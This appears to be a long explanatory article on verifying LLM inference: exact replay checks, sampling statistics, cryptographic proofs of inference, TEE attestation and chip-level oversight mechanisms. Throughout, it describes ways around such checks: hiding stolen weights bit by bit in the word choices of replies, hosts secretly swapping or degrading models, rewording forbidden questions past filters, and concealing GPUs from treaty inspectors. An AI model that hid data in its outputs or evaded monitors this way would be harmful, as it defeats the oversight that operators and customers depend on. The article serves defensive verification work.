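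With exact replay, the verifier only has to check whether the results match, and a cheating host that recorded the five items truthfully cannot blame a mismatch on rounding. Falsifying the records is also risky for the host, because rounding differs between chips, programs and batch sizes. If a host slipped unreported requests into a batch, the last digits of the results would often change, and the verifier would notice. This does not work if the host uses programs that give the same result for every batch size, so Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require hosts to use programs whose rounding reveals what inspectors want to know.

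In Cankaya's tests, a verifier who reran the model on a different type of GPU, without imitating the original one, could still tell which format the weights were in. But the differences between the chips hid the batch size and the number of GPUs.

### Limiting the data hidden in replies

Shared seeds also help a company protect its model's weights from an attacker who has taken over the server and is smuggling the weights out in the wording of replies. For example, after "The landlord must return the", the attacker could choose *deposit* to send a 0 or *money* to send a 1. Both words read naturally, and an accomplice who knows the code recovers one bit.

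*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a separate, isolated server that recomputes a random selection of replies using their recorded seeds. In the example, the seed makes *money* the only acceptable word, so the attacker can't use the choice of word to send hidden data. The attacker has a choice only where two totals are so close that ordinary rounding differences could produce either word, which happened at about 2% of positions in the experiments. If each of these positions offers two acceptable words, a 500-token reply can hide about 10 bits.

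An attacker who can choose among $n$ acceptable tokens can hide at most $\log_2 n$ bits in that choice. The researchers added up these limits for replies of up to 500 tokens from four open models. They included tokens that failed the check, since even an honest model produces a few. A failed token counted as 3 bits if it was among the model's eight most likely. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker could send less than 0.5% of the data that unchecked replies could carry. The false positive rate is less clear, because the paper gives it as 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions.

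In the researchers' example, stealing a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of replies a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. By then the company might have found the intruder or replaced the model. The estimate is cautious in assuming that the attacker makes perfect use of every acceptable token. But the researchers measured ordinary chat prompts, and an attacker might find prompts that produce many more near-ties.

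The scheme also depends on a log that the attacker can't alter and on random selections that the attacker can't predict. It doesn't cover other ways of getting data out, such as hiding it in the timing of replies. Cankaya points out that exact replay would close even the gap left by near-ties, because only one word would then be acceptable at every position.

### How many replies to check

A verifier rarely needs to replay everything. If a share $f$ of replies is false, a randomly chosen reply is honest with probability $1-f$, and $k$ of them are all honest with probability $(1-f)^k$. The chance of finding at least one false reply is therefore

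$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

| Share of false replies | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

Checking 3,000 replies is as effective for a host with a billion replies as for one with a million, because the total number of replies does not appear in the formula. This holds as long as the total is much larger than the sample. The host must not be able to predict which replies the verifier will choose, or it can be honest with those and cheat on the rest.

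The formula also assumes that every check is conclusive, which is reasonable for exact replay but not for Token-DiFR on single replies. If a check recognises only half of the false replies, the chance of finding at least one in 3,000 checks falls from 95% to 78%. At a false positive rate of 1%, the verifier would also flag about 30 honest replies, compared with an expected three false replies in the sample. Token-DiFR is better suited to judging a host as a whole by pooling tokens from many replies. Pooling works well for a constant fault but less well for a host that cheats only occasionally.

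Computing costs on GPUs are modest. Cankaya considers a sample of 3,200 requests averaging 6,000 tokens each, most of them in the question. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, and at that rate processing the sample would cost less than about $100.

Imitating GPUs on ordinary processors is much slower. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that three large server processors could do the arithmetic alone for the sample in a day, and that imitating the rounding as well would take at least ten times as many. *Hawkeye*'s unoptimised program takes about 50 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro to multiply two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. At that speed, processing the same sample in a day would take roughly 16,000 M4 Pros. Cankaya's estimate is plausible only if someone writes much faster code.

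Random checks protect customers as a group, but if a host falsified only one of a million replies, 3,000 checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding it. The letting agent would do better to check her own reply. A reply of at least 300 tokens may be enough to reveal a heavily quantized model.

### Who can run the check

The verifier needs the weights, the full input and the seed. Open release gives everyone the weights, so a customer, a journalist or a rival company can run the check without asking the developer.

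The host still has to provide the full input and the seed. The full input includes the hidden system prompt, and the older prompt at Cerebras and DeepInfra shows how much that can affect the result. The host must let customers set the seed, and it must use a sampler they can copy. The popular serving program vLLM already allows this. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that hosts of open models agree on a standard sampler so that verifiers don't have to write a separate check for each company.

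Speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up replies, makes the check harder. A small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. The verifier would need to run both models, and the host would have to record how it arrived at each token. Karvonen and colleagues describe how such a check could work but have not tested it.

Only the company that runs a closed model, or an auditor it trusts with the weights, can replay the model's replies. The company's staff can still use the check to look for faults like the one in Claude's sampler. An outside auditor would have to work on the company's premises or under strict secrecy, and would see customers' questions as well as the weights. The letting agent can't replay Claude's replies herself, so she has to rely on Anthropic's own checks, an auditor, or a cryptographic proof, which lets a host show how it produced a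 reply without handing over the weights.

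## Proving which model produced a reply

A company that keeps its weights secret can still convince an outsider that it ran the promised model. It publishes a commitment to the weights, then attaches to each reply a proof that those weights produce that reply to the question. The outsider can check the proof on an ordinary computer, without a GPU or access to the weights.

Anthropic called this technique provable inference in its earlier promise to build a prototype, quoted in *AViD Workshop 2026*. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that the company had explored a different method in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that Anthropic published an open-source prototype called FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare also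 worked on it. Neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to use it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*.

### From commitment to proof

Suppose the host of a closed model offers such proofs. The exchange with the letting agent would go like this:

1. The host calculates a commitment to its weights and publishes it.
2. The agent sends her question about deposits.
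3. The host runs the model and returns the reply.
4. From the weights, the question, the reply and the intermediate results, the host calculates a proof.
5. The agent runs a checking program on the commitment, the question, the reply and the proof, and it accepts or rejects.

A useful proof system must let an honest host pass and give a dishonest one almost no chance of passing. If the weights are secret, it must also be zero-knowledge, meaning the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

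The claim has to be precise. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system in which the claim also covers the decoding settings and a random number that the customer sends. The sampling seed comes from a hash of that number, the commitment, the prompt and the settings, so the host can't try different seeds until it gets a reply it likes. The host could still refuse to answer and hope that the customer's next number leads to a reply it prefers, so Solberg suggests that customers count refusals.

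### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices. The sumcheck protocol, a method from the early 1990s, lets a checker confirm the result with far less work than the multiplication took. Take a tiny example:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

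$A$ holds the model's internal numbers at some point, $B$ holds weights, and $C$ is the result that the host claims. The checker picks two random numbers, say $x=2$ and $y=3$, and uses them to blend the four entries of $C$ into one. The first row counts $1-x$ times and the second $x$ times, and the first column counts $1-y$ times and the second $y$ times:

$$(-1)(-2)\cdot 19+(-1)(3)\cdot 22+(2)(-2)\cdot 43+(2)(3)\cdot 50=100.$$

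Blending the rows of $A$ in the same way gives (5, 6), and blending the columns of $B$ gives (8, 10). If $C$ is correct, $5\cdot 8+6\cdot 10$ must also be 100, and it is.

In a real model this last sum has thousands of terms, and the checker doesn't have the weights to calculate them. The host therefore draws a straight line through 5 and 6, which is $5+k$, and another through 8 and 10, which is $8+2k$. It sends their product:

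$$g(k)=(5+k)(8+2k)=40+18k+2k^2.$$

The checker confirms that $g(0)+g(1)=40+60=100$ and picks a random $k$, say 4, where $g(4)=144$. It then has to confirm only one value on each line, 9 for $A$ and 16 for $B$, whose product is 144.

If the host changes the 50 in $C$ to 51, the blended value becomes 106, so the host needs a different polynomial, perhaps $43+18k+2k^2$. At $k=4$ this gives 147, but the true lines still give 144. Two different quadratics agree at two points at most, and the host doesn't know which $k$ the checker will pick. Sable draws each $k$ from about $2^{124}$ possibilities, so the host has almost no chance of passing by luck. For sums of 4,096 terms the protocol takes 12 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms.

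The host proves the value 16 against its published commitment. The 9 belongs to $A$, which is the result of an earlier step in the model, so the host proves that step the same way. The checks move backwards through the layers until they reach the words of the question, which the agent knows.

The host can build the proof without exchanging messages with her. It gets each "random" number by hashing everything in the proof so far, and it can't in practice control the results. It then sends her one finished file, which anyone else can check years later.

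### Why the model has to use whole numbers

Sumcheck tests exact equations. Ordinary models use floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the order of addition, so the equations hold only approximately. The main systems therefore convert the model to integers first. In Sable, each weight becomes a whole number between −127 and 127, a fixed rule governs rounding, and lookup tables replace functions such as the exponential. The host proves that each value it looked up is in the table.

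The proof calculates with integers modulo a prime, so numbers start again from zero when they reach it. Modulo 7, for example, 3 × 4 gives 5. If a host could push a sum past the prime, it might pass off a wrong result as correct. Sable's prime is 2,130,706,433, and a single sum in the model can reach about 530 million, so Solberg had to show that every quantity stays in range.

The table lookups need a limit for the same reason. The proof adds up one fraction per lookup, and if a host used the same false entry exactly 2,130,706,433 times, those fractions would add up to zero. A proof for 4,096 tokens involves about 108 billion lookups, so Solberg splits them into 103 groups, each with fewer lookups than the prime.

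The converted model differs slightly from the original. Solberg compared several versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Version | Same most likely token as the 16-bit model | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating point | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
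| Sable's integers | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

The drop in exam scores is small enough that many customers would accept it, though common 8-bit versions have a smaller drop. According to Solberg, the output of FlashProve's integer model differed from that of its 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

These disagreements matter more to a host that wants to keep serving the ordinary model and prove its replies afterwards. Anthropic scored 192 stored replies from a floating-point version, and Ticong reports that none matched the integer model's top choice at every position. This is roughly what one would expect, because if each token independently had a 6.8% chance of disagreeing, a 100-token reply would match throughout about once in 1,100 cases. An honest host would fail the strict test nearly every time unless it served the integer model.

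### What a proof costs

In 2024, zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Two years later, FlashProve proved about 110 tokens per second for a far larger model. The next table uses Solberg's figures, except for VerInf, an earlier system whose time Infobae takes from Anthropic's report. The table's last column divides the proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of weights each token uses.

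| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time | Tokens per second | Trillionths of a second per weight and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13B | 2,048 | 803 s | 2.6 | 30 |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,000 | 14.3 hours | 0.02 | About 3,200 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | 110 | 0.56 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 44 | 0.69 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 398 s | 41 | 0.75 |

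Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion weights, but it uses only about 16 billion of them for any one token. FlashProve exploits this and works only for mixture-of-experts models. It is about 54 times as fast as zkLLM, based on the last column. Part of the gain comes from better hardware, since zkLLM ran on an older A100 and FlashProve on an H100. Another part comes from calculating with shorter numbers. zkLLM's are about 255 bits long, while FlashProve uses 64 bits and Sable 31, both short enough for a processor to handle in one piece.

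Attestable, a company that launched in August 2026 with $20 million, claims 53 to 77 tokens per second for a different model. It has not published its code, and noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the company calls its benchmarks alpha results.

Proving still takes much more computation than running the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives an overhead of about 72 times per GPU across FlashProve's runs and 94 times at the heaviest load. The baseline is an ordinary serving program that only reads prompts, which is the least demanding thing a model does. In Solberg's serving program, reading a prompt took about 0.3 milliseconds per token, while writing a reply to a single customer took 37. The overhead would be much smaller if measured against writing a long reply on a quiet server. On a busy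 server that writes many replies at once, the gap between reading and writing narrows and most of the overhead returns.

Each proof costs little. Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents at $2.50 per GPU-hour. FlashProve uses about 9 seconds of GPU time for each 1,024-token request, which would cost roughly 0.65 cents at the same rate. A host could also prove only some replies. If customers demanded proofs for one reply in a hundred, chosen at random after the host had answered, an 80-fold overhead would fall to 0.8 times the compute needed to process the prompts.

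The delay may bother customers more. FlashProve reaches its top speed by working on 24 requests together, so each proof arrives nearly four minutes after work on the batch begins. That is fast enough for an audit but too slow for someone who wants to check a reply before acting on it. Checking then takes another 17 seconds with 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds with one.

Each proof is also about 19 megabytes, several thousand times the size of the text it covers. A billion of them would need 19 petabytes of storage.

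### Keeping the weights secret

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, because the host must open 153 randomly chosen places in every column of its encoded weights to convince the checker. One proof reveals very little, but Solberg calculates that about 19,000 would be enough to reconstruct every weight. Since a company using Sable for a closed model would eventually expose the whole model, Solberg recommends the system, as it stands, only for open models.

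A customer who has a GPU can check an open model's reply by replaying it, which takes a small fraction of the computation needed for a proof. The proof is therefore mainly useful to a customer or auditor who can't run the model, or who needs evidence that other people can check later without running it.

FlashProve masks the weights with random numbers, and one 39-minute preparation provides enough masking for 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests. A host with 1,000 GPUs making proofs continuously would use that up in less than two days and have to prepare again. If preparing again creates a new commitment, customers will want assurance that it covers the same weights as the old one.

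Anthropic also warns that the time taken to produce a proof could leak information about the weights, and the prototype does not address this risk. Even without this leak, the model's architecture remains visible. This may be acceptable for Maverick, whose design is public, but developers of closed models often treat the number of layers or experts as a trade secret.

### One token or the whole reply

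By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token. It shows that the stated token is the integer model's most likely next token after a given text of up to 1,024 tokens. If the text is "The landlord may keep the" and the stated token is *deposit*, the proof shows that the model would have chosen *deposit*, but the host could have written the first five words itself.

An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply. Anthropic measured no difference in speed, which makes sense because one pass over a text gives the logits at every position. However, this setting accepts some tokens that are not the model's first choice, so the strength of the evidence depends on how far below the highest logit a token can fall and still pass. If the setting allowed any token within one logit of the best, for example, both *deposit* and *money* would pass after "The landlord must return the". Ticong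 points out that passing this looser test does not establish how the text was produced.

Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including random sampling and the rule for when to stop. Suppose the model writes "The landlord must return the deposit unless the tenant has damaged the flat", and the host cuts the reply after *deposit*. The model generated every remaining token, so a token-by-token check accepts the shortened version. Sable rejects it because a reply must end with a stop token or at the agreed maximum length. According to Solberg, FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as a shorter one.

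This coverage requires a bigger file. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens takes up 135 mebibytes, seven times as much as FlashProve's for 1,024, and one processor core needs 19 seconds to check it. Solberg plans to address this with a second, much smaller proof that the checking program accepted the first one, but most of that part has not been built yet.

### Checking samples of the ordinary computation

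Another way to reduce the computation needed for a proof is to check only random parts of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the host commits to a record of all intermediate results and then reveals entries along randomly chosen paths. In tests on Llama 2 7B and an image classifier, proving took milliseconds instead of minutes. This gives weaker evidence, because a small deviation may lie outside the sample.

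*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies sampling to the floating-point model that customers use. Song is an independent researcher, the system is not an Anthropic product, and the paper is an unreviewed preprint. While the model runs, the serving program records the numbers passing between its parts. A separate program later commits to this record and proves that randomly selected parts are correct within normal rounding. The check of each part starts from its recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't accumulate across layers as they would between a floating-point model and its integer version.

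This solves the problem of the 192 mismatched replies, but the guarantee is much weaker. By default, a host can get just under half of the computation wrong or replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that tolerance requires more samples.

| Share of wrong computation below which a host can pass | Samples | Proving cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
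| 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | About 2 times |
| 20% | 981 | About 3 times |
| 10% | 2,073 | Nearly 7 times |

The number of samples is large because a host can prepare a proof, see which samples the hash selects and start again if they are unfavourable. With a tolerance of one half, ten random samples would miss a fault in half of the parts only about once in 1,000 times, but Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts. The samples form three groups of 105, and the chance that 105 samples all miss is one in $2^{105}$, which leaves a wide margin even after that many attempts.

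Song defends the default by pointing out that realistic cheats affect most of the calculation. A host that sends a request to a cheaper model gets every part wrong. When Song quantized all of a model's matrix multiplications, the parts that failed the check made up 68% of the computation. This rose to 100% under a rule that also counts a part as failed if the parts feeding it are faulty.

The argument is reasonable for a host that wants to save money, but a host that wants to change the advice can stay far below the threshold. It can run the full model and insert the word "not" into a 200-token reply about deposits, which changes 0.5% of the tokens. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from what the system protects against. Some money-saving cheats also get through. One trick sets part of the model's memory of the earlier text to zero. Song estimates that this could save about 70%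 of the cost of processing a prompt, while only about 4% of the computation would count as wrong. Song considers the trick too exotic for a real host to bother with and has not measured its effect on the replies.

The prototype is far from frontier scale. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has less than 1/500 as many weights as Maverick, took 450 seconds of GPU time.

### What the customer has to trust

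If the host supplies both the commitment and the proof, the letting agent learns only that some fixed set of weights produced the reply. The host could have committed to a cheap model from the start, so she needs the commitment to come from someone who can vouch for which model it covers. With Sable and an open model, anyone can recalculate the commitment from the published weights and conversion program, but for a closed model she has to rely on an evaluator or regulator.

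An evaluator could provide the link, but only with some preparation. Suppose a safety institute tests a closed model in May through the company's service, and the agent uses the same service in June. The institute would have to demand proofs for the replies during the test, check them against one commitment and publish that commitment with its findings. Otherwise the company could have used a stronger or safer model for the test. UA.News mentions that FlashProve could prevent several abuses, including secretly using a more expensive model to inflate scores.

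The institute should also test the version that customers will get. If it examines the 16-bit model and the host serves the integer version, its results apply only roughly. FlashProve's demonstration used weights that a third party had compressed to 4 bits, and a proof for those weights does not apply to a reply from Meta's original weights.

Anthropic and its partners wrote mathematical proofs of the protocol's security in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. They also wrote a slow reference version of the checking program in Lean. A faster C++ version, meant for everyday use, gave the same result on every test proof but has no such guarantee. Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean version and the working code. Claude helped to optimise the software. Someone still has to read the Lean statements to confirm that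 they express the intended claims.

Even a perfect proof checker works only if whoever runs the model supplies a proof, and someone running an open model on their own laptop has no reason to do so.

### Prompts, filters and routing

In June 2026, a dispute arose over the silent degradation of Claude Fable for some requests. How much a proof could settle in such a dispute depends on how the host degrades the service. A host that sends a request to a weaker model can't produce a valid proof for the promised model's commitment, so a customer who insists on one will notice. But a host can also keep the promised model and add a hidden instruction to give shorter or less careful answers. A proof that covers only the weights will still pass, because the instruction changes the reply without changing the weights.

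Sable avoids the second problem by requiring the host to show the customer the entire input, including the host's system prompt. Many companies would refuse, because they consider their prompts secret or don't want to help people get around them. Song's design keeps the prompt hidden but includes it in the commitment, along with the conversation template, the sampling rule and the number formats. A host would then have to publish a new commitment to change its instructions, and customers could see the new commitment even if they couldn't read the prompt.

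A classifier that screens the question first is harder to cover. It might flag the question as risky and select a stricter prompt or a weaker model. Song leaves separate classifiers out of the first version and suggests giving them their own commitments. To explain a degraded reply, the host would also have to commit to the threshold and the routing rule, and prove that the classifier's score for that question led to the choice of prompt or model.

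Zero-knowledge proofs suit this task fairly well, since the host can keep the classifier's weights secret, and the extra computation should be small if the classifier is much smaller than the main model. A harder problem is that the customer would find out whenever the filter had acted. Honest customers want to know this, but it also helps an attacker reword a forbidden question until it gets through.

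A complete proof would have to cover every program that can affect the reply, and each would have to be converted separately into exact arithmetic. A chip that signs a statement about the software loaded on it could cover all those programs with much less computation, but the customer would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

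## Attestation by the chip

Many recent processors can sign a statement about the software loaded on them, a process called attestation. The software runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the processor that isolates it from the machine's owner.

### From the factory key to the first prompt

Suppose the letting agent puts her question about deposits to a host that runs its model in a TEE. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how to build such a service. With the safeguards that Gloria Z adds, an exchange goes like this:

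1. At the factory, the manufacturer fixes a secret key in the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the chip hashes each piece of firmware and software before running it, and combines the hashes into one value, the measurement.
3. The serving program, now inside the TEE, creates a fresh pair of keys for its connections with customers.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, the firmware versions, a hash of the program's public key and a random number from the agent's app.
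5. The app checks the signature, the certificate and the measurement. Only then does it open an encrypted connection to the holder of the program's key and send the question.

The chip builds the measurement the way a host chains log entries, so changing any piece of software changes the final value. The app compares that value with the one the host has published for its current software. The random number stops the host from presenting a report that the chip signed before the software changed.

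The TEE also keeps the host from reading the conversation. The processor encrypts the data it writes to memory, so the hypervisor, the program that divides a machine among several users, can read only encrypted data. Early TEEs protected a single small program that developers had to write specially. Newer ones from Intel and AMD protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so a host can run an ordinary serving program inside one. The GPU is a separate device with its own key and report. Software in the virtual machine checks that report and encrypts the link between the processor and the GPU.

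The reply comes back through the same encrypted connection. Since only the program named in the report has the private key, the agent's app can be sure that this program sent the reply. The tenant can't be sure, because both ends share the same secret once the connection is open, so the agent could have made up a reply and encrypted it herself. To give the tenant evidence, the program would have to sign each question and reply with a key that the chip's report covers.

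### Tying the weights to the report

A server loads its weights from disk after it starts, when the chip has already finished the measurement, so the measurement does not cover the weights. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in TEEs, describes how its Modelwrap software works around this limitation.

Modelwrap downloads a specified version of a model from Hugging Face, packs it into a read-only disk image and divides the image into 4-kilobyte blocks. It hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes groups of 128 hashes until a single 32-byte hash, the root, covers the whole model. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks, and five steps of hashing lead from any block to the root.

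Tinfoil puts the root in the operating system kernel's start-up instructions, which are part of the measurement. Whenever the serving program reads a block of weights, the kernel hashes the block and compares the result with the tree. If they don't match, the program gets an error instead of the data. The report therefore fixes which weights the server can load, even though the chip signed the report before the weights arrived. Android phones have used the same kernel component to detect altered system files since 2013.

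Anyone can run Modelwrap on the same open model and check that the root matches. A closed model's root shows only that the host is using the same weights as before. Customers still need an evaluator to tell them which model the root belongs to, as they do with the commitments used in cryptographic proofs.

These checks add little overhead. The hashes increase the size of the disk image by 0.8%, and preparing the 554-gigabyte Kimi K2 took Tinfoil 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Loading a model takes about 80% longer, but a server normally does this only when it starts. The checks stop once the weights are in the GPU's memory.

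Running the model inside the TEE also adds overhead, which Cai and colleagues measured for Llama 3 8B on one H100 GPU.

| Measure | Requests at once | Without TEE | With TEE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

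The last row matters most to a busy host, because it charges by the token. A loss of 3% is tiny compared with FlashProve's overhead of about 72 times. But Cai and colleagues used a small model that fits on one GPU, and Nvidia has since released two newer generations of chips. A large model runs on many GPUs, which would also have to encrypt the data they exchange, and that could increase the loss.

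### The 2025 case for hardware

Cai and colleagues turned to TEEs after trying to catch dishonest hosts with software alone. They trained classifiers to distinguish the replies of four models from those of the same models in 8-bit versions, but accuracy stayed close to 50%, about the same as guessing. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family, and even that often failed when a hidden instruction told the model to claim to be Llama. Exam scores barely differed between versions, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2% on MMLU and its 8-bit version 77.8%.

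Model Equality Testing, which compares large collections of replies, could detect quantization in the larger models. But it did no better than chance when the host used the quantized version for only a fifth of requests. Cai and colleagues also sent 100 questions to commercial hosts at temperature 0, and no reply exactly matched the one from their own copy of the model. Log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token it generated, were a stronger signal, but four of the eleven hosts they surveyed did not provide them.

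They concluded that no software method could reliably expose a determined host, and called TEEs "the most robust solution" against such evasion. They said the main obstacle was that hosts would have to adopt TEEs.

Later work has weakened the case for open models. The replay test of Karvonen and colleagues doesn't need identical replies, and at temperature 0 it works without the host's help. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) deals with hosts that substitute a model only some of the time. Its method fingerprints the promised model using a trusted service, then estimates what share of another service's replies come from a substitute. Its main benchmark covers 16 models from ten families.

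FlashProve has shown that the host of a closed model can prove a reply without a TEE, but in 2026 such proofs are still far too expensive to attach to every reply. The host therefore still needs a TEE to give outsiders evidence about every reply at close to its normal price. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that real-time proofs for frontier models look increasingly plausible in the coming years.

### What can go wrong

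Anyone who obtains a chip's secret key can sign a report about software the chip never ran. Anyone who controls the manufacturer's power to certify keys can forge such a report without a chip. A few companies, mainly AMD, Intel and Nvidia, hold that power, and Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of the scheme to accept. A customer worried about a host cutting costs can probably tolerate it, but China would have little reason to accept an American manufacturer's signature as evidence about an American data centre. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra would let outsiders inspect the security circuits, but they would still have to trust the factory that makes the chips.

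TEEs also give weak protection against people who can open the server. In 2025, several research teams extracted secrets from Intel and AMD systems with cheap devices placed between the processor and its memory, and both companies replied that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks. The host usually owns the building, so it has the physical access these attacks require. *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it.

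Some attacks need only software. PlunderVolt, for example, used an Intel processor's voltage controls to cause errors that leaked keys. Manufacturers can often fix such faults with new firmware, so the attestation report lists the firmware versions. A well-designed app refuses to connect if any version has a known fault, so a host that delays its updates loses its customers' connections.

A host can also cheat without attacking the chip if the measurement leaves something out. Trail of Bits, a security firm that audited WhatsApp's TEE-based AI service, treated such gaps as a major source of weaknesses. For instance, if a host could set the system prompt through an unmeasured setting, it could tell the model to give shorter answers without changing the attestation report.

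Even a complete measurement is only a hash, so someone has to find out what the measured software does. Cai and colleagues say that the host must publish its serving program, though it can keep the weights secret. Outsiders, or a builder they trust, also need to compile the published code and get exactly the same file. Gloria Z notes that such reproducible builds are not yet the norm.

According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current TEEs are typically unsuitable for frontier models whose weights take up several terabytes. The weights alone of a two-terabyte model would fill the memory of 25 H100s, and the host would have to attest every chip and protect the links between them.

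A report about one virtual machine also doesn't reveal what else the computer is doing. The host can start a second virtual machine that runs a different model without logging, and neither machine can detect the other. This is a serious gap for an inspector enforcing a treaty, though not for the letting agent, whose app refuses to connect to the wrong machine. Gloria Z estimates that if a data centre with 10,000 GPUs left 1% of them out of its reports, those GPUs could carry out $10^{24}$ operations in about 100 days. That is the strict limit in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk. To close the gap, inspectors would probably need measurements from outside the chip, such as power use and network traffic.

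### Filters and logs that no person reads

Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil have designed AI services around TEEs to convince customers that company staff can't read their chats. Gloria Z proposes using the same technology for oversight. The host would build the safety rules into the serving program, and the chip would attest to the whole program.

In the letting agent's case, the program would first check that she was entitled to use the service. An identity company could confirm her age, for example, with a zero-knowledge proof that reveals nothing else about her. A classifier would then screen her question. If the classifier flagged it, the program would pass the question to a second model in another TEE, which would decide what to do under its own published rules. The program would record metadata, such as how much computing the reply took, and regularly add a summary to a log that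 nobody can secretly alter. An auditor would check the code and the chips' reports without seeing any chats. Auditors could use the same method to check that a government isn't using the service for surveillance.

A court could not make the host hand over chats that it had never been able to read, as one did with 20 million ChatGPT conversations. But users would still have to accept a good deal:

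- A program reads every message. If it misjudges an innocent question, no member of staff can look at the conversation unless the user shows it to them.
- The privacy of the chats depends on the chip's manufacturer and on the physical security of the server. Someone who defeats the TEE can read them.
- The host can release a new version that keeps the chats. Its measurement will differ, but most users will depend on experts to read the new code and raise the alarm.
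- The timing and volume of encrypted traffic can still give away who is talking to the service.
- Data that leaves the TEE loses its protection. Gloria Z gives the example of someone who runs a personal assistant in a TEE but has it send every prompt to Claude's ordinary service, where Anthropic receives the text.

Investigators would also lose evidence. OpenAI could not have learned from a log of times and computing use which Medicare files its agent had opened. A host could keep encrypted transcripts and split the key with a court, so that neither could open them alone. That would help after an incident, but the host could no longer promise that nobody will ever read the chats.

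### Proposals for the chip itself

Attested sessions are already on sale. Researchers and lawmakers have also proposed mechanisms that would make the chip, or software tied to it, report or restrict the chip's use more broadly. Of the four mechanisms in the table, only location checks are widely used.

| Mechanism | What it would reveal about inference | Could existing chips use it? | State in December 2026 |
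|---|---|---|---|
| Signed workload records | Which model ran and when, with hashes of its inputs and outputs | Partly, if they have a TEE | Small prototypes |
| Location checks | Nothing | Yes, with added software | In use on over 100,000 GPUs |
| Usage licences | At most, how much computing the chip did | Perhaps, with new firmware | Proposed |
| FlexHEG | Whatever the parties agree to check | The full version needs new hardware | Proposed |

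**Signed workload records** would show which server and model produced an output and when, using hashes to keep the contents private. A program inside a TEE can write such records today, but only about its own work. Researchers have tested protocols of this kind with small models on ordinary processors, and Gloria Z says the protocols still need trials with frontier models. A record of everything the chip does would have to come from the hardware, for example the counters that engineers use to tune performance. But the CounterSEVeillance attack showed that such counters can leak the secrets a TEE is meant to protect.

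**Location checks** can rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the answer. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers after $t$ milliseconds can be at most about $100t$ kilometres away. A GPU that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most about 500 kilometres away, so it can't be in China. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the answer arrive sooner. The method fails if the smuggler extracts the chip's key, because any computer in Singapore could then use it to answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

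The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a prototype for the H100 that a small team built in a few weeks from readily available software. In principle, the same approach would work for chips already exported from the United States.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is software that customers install on their servers to collect data such as temperature, power use and network delay. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), the software signs this data with a certificate that Nvidia places in each data-centre GPU at the factory. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it runs on the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, and can also attest to the hardware's identity and configuration on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. None of this data identifies the model a customer is running or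 its outputs.

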